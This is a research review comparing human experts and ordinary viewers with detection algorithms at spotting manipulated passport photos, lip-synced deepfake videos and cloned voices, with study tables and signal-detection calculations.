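Davis, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *The super‐recogniser advantage extends to the detection of digitally manipulated faces*, tested this skill directly. The conference poster by Busch, Davis and colleagues, *Does the 'super recogniser' advantage extend to the detection of digitally manipulated faces?*, describes 89 super-recognizers and 92 controls from the University of Greenwich volunteer database. Participants saw a trusted photograph beside a suspect one for 15 seconds, then decided whether the suspect one was manipulated. The study used two tests of 60 pairs each.

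| Suspect photograph | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 30 | 45 |
| Morph | 15 | 7 |
| Retouched | 10 | 6 |
| Face-swap | 5 | 2 |

Both groups performed above chance, and super-recognizers had a higher d′ on both tests. Their advantage did not come from working more slowly. According to NTNU's *They never forget a face*, super-recognizers were better at detecting morphs and at recognising genuine photographs.

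The 787 participants in these tests, who included super-recognizers, performed modestly as a group. Their average hit and false-alarm rates imply a d′ of about 0.8 on the first test and 1.3 on the second. Even people who do noticeably better than that will make many mistakes.

Davis and colleagues found that scores on face tests, self-rated ability and response times together explained over 20% of the variation in d′, a multiple correlation of about 0.45. Some of this comes from response times rather than skill with faces. The relation is stronger than in Chow's experiment, where face recognition explained 4% of the variation for generated portraits. But if the calculation covered these same two groups, it probably overstates the relation in the general population, because half of the participants were selected for their exceptional ability.

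If matching explains the super-recognizers' advantage, that advantage should be largest for morphs and face-swaps and smallest for retouching, where the identity stays the same. The two tests contained only seven face-swaps in total, so most of the evidence would have to come from morphs and retouched pictures.

The advantage appeared whether half or a quarter of the pictures were altered, but even a quarter is probably far more than an officer would see at work. In Davis's matching experiments, people made more errors when the cases they were looking for were rare. David Robertson, one of the researchers on the passport test, still recommends choosing people with this natural talent to check travellers, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*. Davis's results support preferring super-recognizers to people with typical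 face skills, but they don't show how either group compares with software.

### People and an algorithm on the same photographs

Ibsen, Nichols and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Face Image Manipulation Detection*, made that comparison with the two passport tests. Their "human examiners" were 787 online participants, of whom only 4.32%, or about 34, said they used face analysis at work. Some were proven super-recognizers, but their scores are reported only as part of the overall average, so the study compared software with a mixed group of mostly amateur participants.

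The algorithm came from Ibsen, Gonzalez-Soler and colleagues (2021), *Differential Anomaly Detection for Facial Images*. A face recognition network converts the two photographs into embeddings, and the program subtracts one from the other. A variational autoencoder has learned from genuine pairs how photographs of one person normally differ, and the program flags differences that don't fit. The program was not trained on altered photographs, which makes the comparison fairer to people who had not practised on them.

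In the developers' 2021 tests, the error rate was below 1% for face-swaps, 2% to 6% for morphs and 18% to 24% for retouching, measured at the cut-off where misses and false alarms were equally common. One would expect this pattern from a program that compares identities.

To compare the algorithm with people, Ibsen and colleagues set its cut-off using a different collection of photographs, as an agency might have to do. They then tried several ways of combining each participant's answers with the algorithm's. The error rates below are calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

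| | First test: accuracy | Altered photos missed | Genuine photos flagged | Second test: accuracy | Altered photos missed | Genuine photos flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average participant | 65.5% | 26% | 43% | 65.3% | 15% | 41% |
| Algorithm | 75.0% | 10% | 40% | 75.0% | 27% | 24% |
| Simple average of the two | 68.1% | 24% | 40% | 68.2% | 14% | 38% |
| Learned combination | 79.0% | 37% | 5% | 84.8% | 32% | 10% |
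| Simple average, doubtful cases only | 79.1% | 17% | 25% | 79.8% | 29% | 17% |
| Learned combination, doubtful cases only | 76.2% | 30% | 17% | 80.9% | 31% | 15% |

The algorithm was about ten points more accurate than the participants on both tests, but it was better at telling fake from genuine only on the first, with a d′ of about 1.5 compared with their 0.8. On the second test, both had a d′ of about 1.3. Participants were less accurate there because they flagged two in five of the genuine photographs, which made up three quarters of the set. Someone who approved every photograph would also have scored 75%.

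These figures for the algorithm are rough because each test used only 60 pictures. On the second test, the algorithm missed four of 15 altered photographs, and one more or one fewer miss would have changed its miss rate by almost seven percentage points.

Averaging each participant's confidence with the algorithm's score was less accurate than using the algorithm alone. Ibsen and colleagues did better by combining the two with a support vector machine, a program that finds a boundary between two classes, which they trained on one test and applied to the other. Its d′ was about 1.9 on the first test and 1.8 on the second. If people and the algorithm made unrelated errors, the best combination would reach about 1.7 and 1.8, so people seem to have contributed information that the algorithm lacked.

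The accuracy figures exaggerate that contribution. Ibsen and colleagues describe gains of more than 13.5 and 19 percentage points over people alone, but the best gains over the algorithm were about four and ten points, and some of that may come from a better cut-off. Under standard signal detection assumptions, the algorithm alone could have reached about 78% and 81% with the best cut-off for each test. Ibsen and colleagues did not train the combination program on the algorithm's scores alone, which would have separated the two effects.

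The learned combination also involved a trade-off that a passport office might not want. On the first test, it flagged far fewer genuine photographs than the algorithm did, but it missed 37% of the altered ones, while the algorithm missed 10%.

In the versions for doubtful cases, people's answers counted only for photographs that the algorithm had flagged with weak suspicion. Those flags were set to cover about a fifth of the photographs. This saves a lot of work, and on the first test, averaging people's scores with the algorithm's reduced false alarms from 40% to 25%. However, people could not catch altered photographs that the algorithm had accepted.

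Accuracy improved somewhat when Ibsen and colleagues selected the better participants. They ranked people by their score on one test and measured how the top 5% did on the other. These groups averaged 69.6% on the first test and 74.3% on the second, where their average was within half a photograph of the algorithm's score. Ranking people by their self-rated skill with faces worked less well, giving averages of 67.8% and 69.5%.

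Pooling ordinary people's judgements may work about as well as selecting the best individuals. Rathgeb, Nichols and colleagues tested 223 people on morphs, face-swaps and retouched photographs in *Crowd–powered Face Manipulation Detection* (2022). When participants saw a real and an altered face together and had to pick the altered one, individuals were right 75.2% of the time, majority votes of three people 81.8% and majority votes of seven 86.9%. If people's errors had been independent, majority votes of seven would have been right about 93% of the time, so some pictures evidently fooled many people at once.

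Ibsen's comparison used software from 2021, and better programs now exist. One of the leading two-image detectors in NIST's evaluation catches roughly 72% of morphs with one false alarm per hundred genuine photographs, according to Biometric Update's report of Ngan's 2026 talk. This corresponds to a d′ of about 2.9. At the same false-alarm rate, someone with the average sensitivity of Ibsen's participants would catch about 7% to 15% of altered photographs. The pictures were different, and the participants' tests also included retouched photographs, but super-recognizers would have to be very far above that average to match the detector.

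## Lip readers and deaf viewers

No known study has tested whether professional lip readers, or people chosen for their lip-reading skill, detect fake videos better than other people. The closest evidence comes from an experiment with deaf viewers, whose lip-reading skill the researchers did not measure. When software had changed only the lips, deaf viewers caught slightly more of the fakes than hearing viewers did, but they also called three times as many real clips fake.

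### What a lip reader can see

Phonemes are the sounds that distinguish one word from another, such as the b in "bat" and the m in "mat". A viseme is the mouth shape that goes with a phoneme. Several phonemes often share a viseme, as p, b and m do. F and v share another, made with the lower lip against the upper teeth. The movements for k and g are mostly out of sight.

Sounds that share a viseme don't look identical. Files, Tjan and colleagues (2015), in *Visual speech discrimination and identification of natural and synthetic consonant stimuli*, showed 12 hearing adults silent pairs of syllables and asked whether the two were the same. On video of a real talker, participants reliably told apart six of the seven pairs that shared a viseme, failing only on k and h. Across these videos and an animated version of the same talker, sensitivity (d′) averaged 1.10 for such pairs and 3.67 for sounds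 from different viseme groups. Naming a sound was harder. Participants picked the real talker's consonant from 15 options 44% of the time, compared with 7% by guessing.

Lip-reading skill varies widely. In a test described in *Neural pathways for visual speech perception*, deaf adults identified from zero to more than 85% of the words in silent sentences, and hearing adults from zero to 75%. With that much overlap, many hearing people must lip-read better than many deaf people, so hearing loss is a poor substitute for a test of the skill.

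The ITPro article *DeepMind's AI can lip read better than humans* reports that a professional lip reader got 12.4% of the words right in 200 clips, while a program from DeepMind and the University of Oxford got 46.8%. The test didn't measure the detection of fakes, but someone who can make out only one word in eight will rarely notice that a mouth is forming the wrong words.

### How a mouth can expose a fake

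A lip-sync generator has to produce a suitable mouth shape for every sound in the new audio. It has little room for error with p, b and m, because a speaker has to close the lips to pronounce them. Agarwal, Farid and colleagues (2020) based a forensic method on this in *Detecting Deep-Fake Videos from Phoneme-Viseme Mismatches*. They transcribed each video and used software to find when each p, b or m began. An analyst then looked at six frames around that moment, beside a picture of the same person with closed lips, and recorded whether the mouth closed in any of the frames.

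In real videos, the mouth closed for 99.7% of these sounds. It closed for 76.8% in a set of fakes of Barack Obama, 18.7% in a set of fakes that another program made from typed text, and 90.9% in four fakes from Instagram and YouTube.

Longer clips give the analyst more chances to find an error. Real speech contains about 0.7 of these sounds per second, so an 11-second clip has about eight. The chance of at least one error in eight is 88% if a generator misses 23% of closures at random, and 53% if it misses 9%. With 30 seconds of video, the manual method correctly classified 97.8% of the Obama fakes and 96.0% of the real videos.

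The analyst only had to say whether a mouth in a still frame was open or closed, which did not require lip reading. Stanford HAI, a university research institute, describes the manual work as effective but slow. A skilled lip reader might notice a missing closure at normal speed, which would save a lot of time, but nobody has tested this.

The method also depends on knowing what the speaker is supposed to be saying, which Agarwal and colleagues knew from a transcript. A deaf viewer without captions doesn't know that the soundtrack contains a b, so an open mouth at that moment is not obviously wrong. The viewer might still find the speech unusually hard to lip-read. Files and colleagues animated a computer model of a face with the recorded movements of a real talker, but the model had no tongue and followed only the outer edge of the lips. Participants named 33% of its consonants correctly,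 compared with 44% for the real talker, and could reliably tell apart only two of the seven similar pairs.

Fake mouths with missing detail might therefore make a lip reader suspicious. But mumbling, bad lighting and low-quality recordings also make speech hard to read, so a lip reader who relied on this cue could reject many real videos.

Hearing viewers can also use timing. Battista, Collesei and colleagues (2025) report in *Lip-Reading* that mouth movements begin 100 to 300 milliseconds before the voice. A fake that gets this timing wrong may look badly dubbed. However, viewers don't always notice when the sound and the mouth conflict. In the McGurk effect, people who hear "ba" while watching a mouth say "ga" often perceive "da". People who hear nothing don't experience this illusion, but they also can't compare the mouth with the sound. Skilled lip readers who can hear, or deaf lip readers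 with accurate captions, may be best able to find a mismatch.

### Deaf and hearing viewers on the same clips

In *What I See is What I Hear*, Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested 80 people in person: 31 with normal hearing, 15 who were hard of hearing, 17 who were deaf and 17 with cochlear implants. These implants give users some access to sound by stimulating the auditory nerve directly. Each participant judged 15 real and 15 fake clips of American politicians and newscasters, without captions. They could replay each clip as often as they liked, and they explained their reasoning after each answer.

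Two of each person's fakes had only a cloned voice, two had only altered lips and two had only a swapped face. The other nine combined a fake voice with a fake face or mouth. The last column gives d′, calculated from each group's hit rate on the clips with only altered lips and its false-alarm rate on all real clips.

| Group | Overall accuracy | Real clips called fake | Voice-only fakes caught | Lips-only fakes caught | d′, lips only |
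|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 88.0% | 11.2% | 90.3% | 83.9% | 2.2 |
| Hard of hearing | 77.6% | 28.9% | 90.0% | 70.0% | 1.1 |
| Cochlear implant | 78.6% | 26.7% | 79.4% | 76.5% | 1.3 |
| Deaf | 73.1% | 33.3% | 41.2% | 91.2% | 1.8 |

The three groups with hearing loss averaged 76.4% accuracy overall, well below the hearing group's 88.0%. Most of the gap came from false alarms. Participants with hearing loss caught 82.5% of all the fakes, compared with 87.1% for hearing participants, but called 29.7% of the real clips fake.

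On clips where only the lips were altered, the deaf group had the highest hit rate of the four groups, at 91.2%, but the differences between groups were not significant (p = 0.18). Each person saw only two such clips, so the deaf participants caught 31 out of 34. At the hearing group's rate, they would have caught 28 or 29, which is two or three fewer.

Once false alarms are counted, the hearing participants were better than the deaf participants at telling fake clips from real ones. For deaf participants, z(0.912) is 1.35 and z(0.333) is −0.43, so d′ is about 1.8. For hearing participants, z(0.839) is 0.99 and z(0.112) is −1.22, so d′ is about 2.2. If the deaf participants had flagged only 11.2% of the real clips, as the hearing group did, a d′ of 1.8 implies that they would have caught about 72% of these fakes, compared with the hearing group's 84%.

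This doesn't show that hearing people are better at detecting altered lips. The 0.4 gap in d′ has a standard error of nearly 0.4, even if every answer counts as independent. Participants could also reject a real clip because of its background or lighting. If Pasternak and colleagues had asked only whether the mouth was genuine, the deaf group might have raised fewer false alarms.

Another comparison shows that the 91.2% is unstable. Four more of each person's clips combined altered lips with a fake voice, and deaf participants caught about 82% of these, calculated from the published totals. The fake voice is unlikely to have misled people who could barely hear it, so the drop of nine percentage points probably reflects chance or differences in how well the generator animated the mouth. Across all the clips with altered lips, deaf participants caught about 85% and hearing participants about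 82%.

Deaf participants were close to guessing when only the voice was fake. They called 41.2% of these clips fake, compared with 33.3% of the real ones, and the difference was not significant. Lip reading could not have helped much, because the faces were genuine and the fake voices spoke the original words. Pasternak and colleagues say captions could make such a fake more dangerous for deaf viewers, because captions carry the message without any trace of the artificial voice. They suggest that captioners could add a warning when a voice sounds distorted or doesn't seem to belong to the speaker.

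It isn't clear why participants with hearing loss rejected so many real clips. They came expecting more fakes, with 51% believing that over 30% of online content was manipulated, compared with 16% of hearing participants. Hearing viewers could also treat a voice that matched the mouth as evidence that a clip was real, but deaf viewers mostly could not. Age may have contributed, since 22% of the participants with hearing loss were 35 or older, compared with 6% of the hearing group, and the older ones tended to be less accurate.

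Hearing participants scored far above the usual range for viewers in video experiments, which is about 57% to 78%. The clips lasted 11 or 23 seconds, and participants could replay them and had to give detailed reasons. The generators were open-source programs from early 2025 or before, so newer fakes might have been harder to detect.

### The cues they named

Deaf participants mostly described faults in the picture. When only the face or lips were fake, they mentioned blur, sharpness or focus in 34% of their explanations, and they were right on 91% of those clips. They noticed blurred mouths and distorted throats, and one described an altered clip as "a moving mouth on a still face". Cochlear implant users paid more attention to face shape and skin texture.

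None of these observations requires lip reading. Someone who can't lip-read can still notice that the mouth is blurrier than the rest of the face. Deaf people may look at mouths more often and more closely, which could help them find such faults. But that would be a different advantage from knowing which sound a mouth is making.

Across all four groups, participants mentioned the match between voice and movement in 31% of their explanations, but deaf participants did so in only 16%. Some deaf participants could hear a little. One reported hearing the voices but not the words, and another complained that the rhythm of the speech did not match the mouth movements.

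Blending faults, such as a face that seemed pasted on, were among the more useful cues. Participants mentioned them for 16.8% of the fakes and 3.0% of the real clips, so a clip that drew this comment was much more likely to be fake. When they mentioned such a fault in a real clip, they judged the clip correctly only 36% of the time. Participants gave all these explanations after deciding, so they may have been justifying an answer they had reached in some other way.

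Pasternak and colleagues had also screened more than 1,000 candidate fakes and discarded those with flicker, distorted mouth interiors or visibly mistimed lips. This removed many of the faults a lip reader might find, so the test provides little evidence of how well lip readers would detect cruder fakes.

### The missing test of lip readers

Pasternak and colleagues grouped people by hearing loss and implant use. Their questionnaire did not measure lip-reading skill or ask how much participants relied on it, and the 17 deaf participants may have ranged from poor to excellent lip readers. All 17 used American Sign Language during the session. Research summarised in *Speechreading Ability Is Related to Phonological Awareness and Single-Word Reading* found that deaf children who prefer spoken language tend to be better lip readers, so signers may not be the best group in which to look for exceptional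 skill.

Suitable lip readers should not be hard to find. Battista and colleagues describe several standard tests of lip reading, including the CUNY Sentence Test, which researchers often use with adults who have hearing loss or cochlear implants. They caution that these tests use few speakers and don't resemble natural conversation. For the brain-imaging experiment in *Reading ability in both deaf and hearing adults*, researchers selected hearing people who were good at lip reading. A study of fakes could do the same to separate the effect of lip-reading skill from that of deafness.

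Such a study could show the same clips with sound, silently, and silently with captions. If good lip readers did better than poor ones only with sound or captions, they would probably be comparing the mouth movements with the words. If they also did better on silent clips without captions, they might be noticing unnatural speech movements or just looking more carefully at the mouth.

### How lip-sync detectors work

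Many lip-sync detectors look for blur, inconsistent shapes or abrupt changes in a series of images of the mouth. Others also use the soundtrack. In *Lips Are Lying* (2024), Liu, She and colleagues describe LipFD, which compares a sequence of video frames with a spectrogram of the sound and also examines close-ups of the face and mouth. It can detect a mouth that opens during silence, for example.

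LipFD classified 95.3% of clips correctly when the fakes came from the generator it had trained on. On fakes from TalkLip, its accuracy fell to 79.3%, and it flagged 34% of the real videos as fake. TalkLip's developers had used a lip-reading program to guide its training, so that the mouths in its videos would form the right words. Other developers could do the same, and the better this works, the fewer wrong mouth shapes a human lip reader will find.

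LADDER, a detector by Chen and Xu (2026), in *LADDER*, uses neither pictures nor sound once it has located 64 points around the mouth. It follows the height of each point from frame to frame. If y(t) is the height in frame t, then y(t+1) − y(t) approximates the point's velocity. Taking differences again gives its acceleration, and a third time gives its jerk, which measures how abruptly the acceleration changes. LADDER calculates the standard deviation of each over one second, written σ₀ for height, σ₁ for velocity, σ₂ for acceleration and σ₃ for jerk, and then compares them:

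sₖ = log σₖ − log σ₀, for k = 1, 2 and 3

A high ratio of σ₃ to σ₀ means that the mouth moves abruptly for the size of its movements. The ratio was between 3% and 38% higher than in real speech for all five generators that Chen and Xu examined. The size of the movements alone was a poor guide, because mouths generated by Wav2Lip moved 39% more than real ones and those generated by IP-LAP moved 31% less. LADDER adds a score based on such ratios to the score of a small neural network.

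Chen and Xu compared several detectors on 202 real videos and 202 fakes from each generator. No detector was trained on this collection, although some were trained on fakes from the same generators. The table gives average AUCs.

| Detector | What it analyses | Light compression | Heavy compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIPINC-V2 | Pictures of the mouth | 0.943 | 0.726 |
| LADDER | Positions of points around the mouth | 0.917 | 0.728 |
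| Xception, retrained | Pictures of the whole face | 0.883 | 0.668 |
| LipFD | Pictures and sound | 0.649 | 0.590 |
| LipForensics | Mouth movement | 0.627 | 0.555 |

LipForensics is the closest system here to a machine lip reader, because it builds on a network that had learned to recognise words from the lips. It still did only moderately better than chance, which shows that skill at reading speech doesn't automatically carry over to recognising a fake mouth. Lip reading could still be useful for detection, because the developers had trained LipForensics to detect fakes on an older collection made largely of other kinds of forgery.

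LADDER performed better than LIPINC-V2 on poor footage. Its AUC was 0.887 against 0.821 under strong blur, and 0.892 against 0.581 in very low light. Heavy compression was much more damaging, and LADDER did no better than chance on heavily compressed IP-LAP fakes. In a separate test with fakes in seven languages, its AUC ranged from 0.798 for Russian to 0.960 for Japanese.

The results with a fixed cut-off are less encouraging than these AUCs. Chen and Xu chose a cut-off that should have flagged 1% of real videos, but on the new collection it flagged 15% of the lightly compressed ones. Across the seven languages, it flagged between 35% and 78%. Adjusting the cut-off with 50 real videos from the new collection brought false alarms below 1%. LADDER then caught only 13% of the fakes from one generator and 2% of those from IP-LAP, although its AUC for IP-LAP was 0.793.

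### Viewers and a detector on re-animated mouths

In *Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech-Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization*, Zong, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested ten people aged 21 to 27 and a detector on the same collection of clips, called SyncSpeech. Some of the fakes put new speech over an untouched video, and in others Wav2Lip also re-animated the mouth to match. The new speech came from either the same speaker or someone else.

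| Clips | Correct answers, viewers | Correct answers, detector |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 91.6% | 99.1% |
| New audio from another speaker, mouth untouched | 86.6% | 95.6% |
| New audio from the same speaker, mouth untouched | 88.4% | 95.9% |
| New audio from another speaker, mouth re-animated | 37.2% | 95.0% |
| New audio from the same speaker, mouth re-animated | 35.0% | 93.4% |

Viewers caught only about 36% of the re-animated clips, but they did better than chance, since they called just 8.4% of the real clips fake. These rates give a d′ of about 1.0 and a strong bias towards answering "real". Without that bias, viewers with the same sensitivity would have caught nearly 70% of these fakes and wrongly flagged about 30% of the real clips. The detector's d′ on the same clips was about 3.9, so most of its lead came from better discrimination.

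These results also suggest that lip readers could be most useful on clips with re-animated mouths, which the generator had fitted to the new words. Lip readers should be good at noticing when an untouched mouth is saying different words from the soundtrack, but ordinary viewers already caught about 87% of those fakes. Viewers needed much more help with the re-animated clips, where a lip reader would have to notice small errors in how the mouth formed the right sounds.

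The detector, C-MIND, tries to find such errors by comparing sound and mouth at every moment. One network turns the sound at time t into a list of numbers, a(t), and another turns a picture of the mouth into a list of the same length, v(t). C-MIND then joins four lists together:

c(t) = [a(t); v(t); a(t) × v(t); |a(t) − v(t)|]

The method multiplies and subtracts matching numbers in the two lists, so the products reflect agreement and the differences reflect disagreement. A classifier learns from labelled clips which patterns indicate a fake.

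Zong and colleagues also tried a simpler version that summarised the sound and the mouth over the whole clip before combining them. It caught about 83% of the re-animated clips but only 6% of those with the wrong words and an untouched mouth, so it was probably detecting visual traces of Wav2Lip rather than mismatched words. The full detector may use such traces too, and Zong and colleagues acknowledge that its decisions could depend partly on the generator.

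C-MIND caught 82.8% of the fakes when a different generator, VideoReTalking, produced the mouths. SyncNet, an older program, caught 80.2%, but it also flagged about 74% of the real videos, while C-MIND flagged about 1%. The ten viewers did not judge the VideoReTalking clips, so there is no human score to compare.

Zong and colleagues describe the human results as context, not as proof that the software is superior. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, none was selected for lip reading, and the detector had trained on 40,000 clips, half of them fake. But the gap on these clips is so large that a bigger sample of ordinary viewers probably wouldn't close it.

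### Comparing scores from different clips

Pasternak and colleagues did not run a detector on their clips, and Chen and Xu did not show theirs to people, so the two sets of results can be compared only roughly. Under the usual signal detection assumptions, a d′ of 2.2 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.94, and a d′ of 1.8 to about 0.90. LADDER's AUC of 0.917 on lightly compressed video would put it between the hearing and the deaf viewers, while its AUC of 0.728 on heavily compressed video would put it well below both. By the same conversion, the ten viewers in the SyncSpeech experiment would score about 0.76, slightly above LADDER on heavily compressed video.

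These rankings mean very little, because the scores depend more on the clips than on whether a person or a machine judges them. Hearing viewers caught 84% of the lips-only fakes in one experiment and 36% of the re-animated clips in the other, with similar false-alarm rates. Pasternak and colleagues used the SyncTalk generator, clips of at least 11 seconds and unlimited replays, while Zong and colleagues used Wav2Lip and clips of half a second to seven seconds. Either set of viewers could seem better or worse than a detector, depending on which collection of clips the detector was tested on.

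## Forensic phoneticians and cloned voices

Very few forensic phoneticians are known to have taken a listening test with synthetic speech. One judged 300 clips for work published in 2020 and 2022, and two took a test reported in 2026. Those two identified most clones from an older generator but only about two thirds of those from ElevenLabs, and in one language, one tended to judge clips genuine while the other tended to judge them synthetic. Measuring particular vowels separates some clones from genuine speech much better than listening does, but software could make most of those measurements.

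### How phoneticians compare voices

In a typical case, a phonetician compares a questioned recording, such as a threatening phone call, with a recording of a suspect. The phonetician listens for each speaker's accent, rhythm, hesitation, breathing, and pronunciation of vowels and consonants.

Phoneticians supplement listening with acoustic measurements. The throat and mouth strengthen some frequencies of the voice. These resonances are called formants, and they shift as the tongue and lips move. The first formant falls as the tongue rises, the second rises as the tongue moves forward, and the third usually falls when the lips are rounded. Formants also depend on the size of the vocal tract, so they differ between people with the same accent. Fairclough, Brown and Kirchhübel note in *Reviewing the performance of formants for Forensic Voice Comparison* that courts in Northern Ireland insist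 on formant analysis.

Phoneticians also measure pitch and assess voice quality, such as whether a voice is breathy or creaky. They usually judge voice quality by ear, and analysts don't always agree. In *Analysing breathy voice in forensic speaker comparison*, Klug, Kirchhübel and colleagues had four forensic analysts rate 22 recordings as breathy or not, then checked the most extreme voices with acoustic measurements. But Pettinato (2020), in *Detection of disguised speech in forensic science by humans and automatic systems*, cites an INTERPOL survey in which 32% of the European agencies relied on listening alone.

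Many analysts express their conclusion as a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(evidence if the suspect was speaking) / P(evidence if someone else was speaking)

Suppose the vowels in the phone call have formant values that occur in 10% of comparable recordings of the suspect and 0.1% of recordings of other men with the same accent, so the likelihood ratio is 100. If the odds that the suspect made the call were 1 to 50 based on the other evidence, they are now 2 to 1. The analyst reports only the ratio, because the court decides the starting odds.

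Kelly and Alexander, who develop speaker recognition software, discuss this practice in the conference abstracts of the International Association for Forensic Phonetics and Acoustics (IAFPA, 2026). They find that the likelihood ratio works well in casework, but that analysts have trouble defining the two competing explanations and getting suitable recordings of other people.

### Same speaker, or a clone?

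Cloning adds an explanation that the usual ratio leaves out. If the caller might have used a clone of the suspect's voice, the relevant ratio is:

LR = P(evidence if the suspect was speaking) / P(evidence if the voice is a clone of the suspect's)

Suppose clones of the suspect produce the same formant values 8% of the time. The ratio is then 10% divided by 8%, or 1.25, which would move odds of 1 to 50 only to 1 to 40. The measurements that strongly favoured the suspect over a stranger barely help distinguish the suspect from a clone. An analyst who reported the ratio of 100 would have correctly compared the suspect with a stranger but could still mislead the court.

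Speaker recognition software, which scores how similar two voices are, can fail badly on fake speech. Researchers often report its equal error rate, the error rate at the cut-off where misses and false alarms are equally common. *Spoofed Samples* (Brown, Fairclough and Kirchhübel, 2020) mentions one kind of fake speech that produced an equal error rate of 57.73%. Guessing gives 50%, so the software tended to score the fakes as better matches for the target than the target's own speech.

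Roegner, Werner and Braun (2026), in *Can Spoofed Voices Compromise an ASR system?*, tested a commercial forensic program on 60 clones of one German speaker's voice, half made with ElevenLabs and half with Zonos, an open-source model. When the program compared each clone with one genuine recording at a time, it rejected all the ElevenLabs clones and 90% of the Zonos clones. Against four genuine recordings combined, it rejected only half of the ElevenLabs clones and none of the Zonos clones. This is unexpected, because more reference speech should normally make a comparison safer. With only one speaker tested, the result may be due to a peculiarity of his voice or of the program's settings.

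Some traditional phonetic measurements have the same weakness. In the IAFPA abstracts, Gerlach, Sagasti and Alexander describe clones of seven British English speakers made with Qwen3-TTS, which anyone can run offline. For the speaker whose results they plot, real and cloned speech overlapped substantially in the long-term distributions of all four formants and in the scores from their company's speaker recognition program. The overlap supports their recommendation to add deepfake detection to forensic analysis, though their company also develops a detector and so has a commercial interest in that advice.

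Detectors also have problems with forensic material. *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios* (2025) describes a program that used mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), numbers that summarise the broad shape of a sound's spectrum. When the clones came from the system it had trained on, 98% of the recordings it flagged were fake. On a set of 12 genuine and 12 cloned recordings from other sources, that fell to 50%, no better than flagging at random. The same research found that background chatter and distortion from an overloaded signal, both common in evidence recordings, made a commercial detector miss clones.

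### Accents and vowels

At the 2026 meeting of the British Association of Academic Phoneticians, Wormald, Gibb-Reid and Hughes presented *Forensic phonetic methods in authentic and synthetic sample comparison*, a plan to find out which features distinguish a cloned voice when the analyst has genuine speech for comparison. They recorded 16 speakers, four each of southern standard British, Yorkshire, Scottish and Hong Kong English. Each speaker gave directions from a map, described a picture and read aloud. The researchers planned to clone every voice with ElevenLabs, using both text-to-speech and voice conversion. The paper has no results and does not test analysts.

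The same researchers reported their first results in the IAFPA abstracts. They examined vowels and the sound r, using a Yorkshire man from outside the group as the source for all the voice conversions. The genuine Scottish and Hong Kong speakers sometimes pronounced the r in words like "car" and never added the extra r that many English people put between vowels, as in "law-r-and order". Their converted voices pronounced the r in words like "car" less often and frequently added the extra one. Southern speakers normally use different vowels in "trap" and "bath", but their converted voices used the same vowel in both, as Yorkshire speakers do.

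Text-to-speech clones were closer to the real speakers but drifted towards standard British or American pronunciation. The Yorkshire clones, for example, used different vowels in "trap" and "bath", which the real speakers did not. A phonetician could explain a difference like this to a jury in a few sentences, which is hard to do with a neural network's score.

The voice conversion results depend heavily on the source speaker, because conversion keeps much of that person's pronunciation. A forger could choose a source with the target's accent. In another experiment in the IAFPA abstracts, McVean found that 212 listeners were more likely to accept a voice as the target's when the dialects matched. Accent errors may therefore expose careless forgers more often than careful ones. It is also unclear how often genuine speakers depart from their usual accent. An analyst would need to know this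 before treating an unusual r as strong evidence.

In *Forensic deepfake audio detection using segmental speech features*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how well individual sounds separate real speech from clones. They took four American speakers from YouTube interviews and two from public collections of clean recordings, then generated more than 250 sentences per speaker with ElevenLabs and Parrot AI. For each speaker, they built one statistical model of measurements from the real speech and another of measurements from the cloned speech. The likelihood ratio for a new measurement is its probability under the first model divided by its probability under the second.

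They compared segmental features, which describe single speech sounds, with global features, which summarise longer stretches of speech. The segmental features were formants at the midpoint of each vowel. The global features were long-term formants, long-term pitch and MFCCs. They scored each feature with the log-likelihood-ratio cost:

Cllr = ½ [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) for real speech + average of log₂(1 + LR) for clones]

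A perfect method scores 0, and one that always gives a ratio of 1 scores 1. Confident errors raise the score sharply. A ratio of 10 adds about 0.14 to the average for real speech but about 3.5 to the average for clones. Yang and colleagues treated scores below 0.4 as good and scores above 0.6 as weak.

| Feature | Cllr, YouTube speakers | Cllr, clean recordings | Equal error rate, all six |
|---|---|---|---|
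| Vowel in "foot" | 0.21–0.31 | 0.42–0.44 | 4–15% |
| Each speaker's second-best vowel | 0.40–0.61 | 0.64–0.76 | 11–28% |
| Long-term formants | 0.66–0.87 | 0.81–0.94 | 21–38% |
| MFCCs | 0.76–0.89 | 0.90–0.92 | 28–37% |
| Long-term pitch | 0.86–0.91 | 0.96–0.97 | 31–42% |

The vowel in "foot" was the best feature for all six speakers. Under the usual signal detection assumptions, its error rates correspond to a d′ of about 2.1 to 3.4, compared with 0.4 to 1.0 for long-term pitch. A clone can evidently match a speaker's overall formant range and still get a particular vowel wrong.

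Genuine speech also changes over time, so Yang and colleagues compared two sessions from each real speaker, usually recorded more than three years apart. For the YouTube speakers, the "foot" vowel separated these sessions less well (Cllr 0.51 to 0.71) than it did real speech from clones. The clones therefore differed from the speakers' voices by more than those voices had changed between sessions.

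Results may be worse in casework. The "foot" vowel is fairly rare in English, so a short clip may contain few examples or none. It also separated two genuine sessions better than any other feature, and its scores varied considerably between repetitions of the analysis, so a small number of examples may have made it look better than it is. Background noise in the YouTube recordings could have affected the formant measurements, and the vowel was less effective with clean recordings.

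More fundamentally, the method needs a model of cloned speech. Yang and colleagues had hundreds of cloned sentences from the same systems they were testing. An analyst who doesn't know which system a forger used would have to guess, and could have the same problem as a detector applied to an unfamiliar generator.

### Phoneticians as listeners

For their test, Brown and colleagues took 150 clips from each of two public collections of real and fake speech, released in 2015 and 2019. From each collection, they chose the speech synthesis method and the voice conversion method that had been hardest for automatic systems to detect. One experienced forensic phonetician judged whether each clip was genuine.

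In *Spoofed speech from the perspective of a forensic phonetician*, Kirchhübel and Brown (2022) summarise their results in words rather than hit and false-alarm rates. One synthesis method produced clips with many characteristics of natural speech, but the phonetician had no trouble detecting some fakes that had been difficult for automatic systems.

That is weak evidence that phonetic training beats software. Some of the reported machine failures, including the 57.73% error rate, came from speaker verification, which checks whose voice is in a recording, not whether the voice is synthetic. People without special training could also beat detectors of that period. Pettinato's survey volunteers had an equal error rate of 10% on a mixture of synthetic, converted and replayed speech, while a detector trained in two different ways had error rates of 35% and 46% on the same clips.

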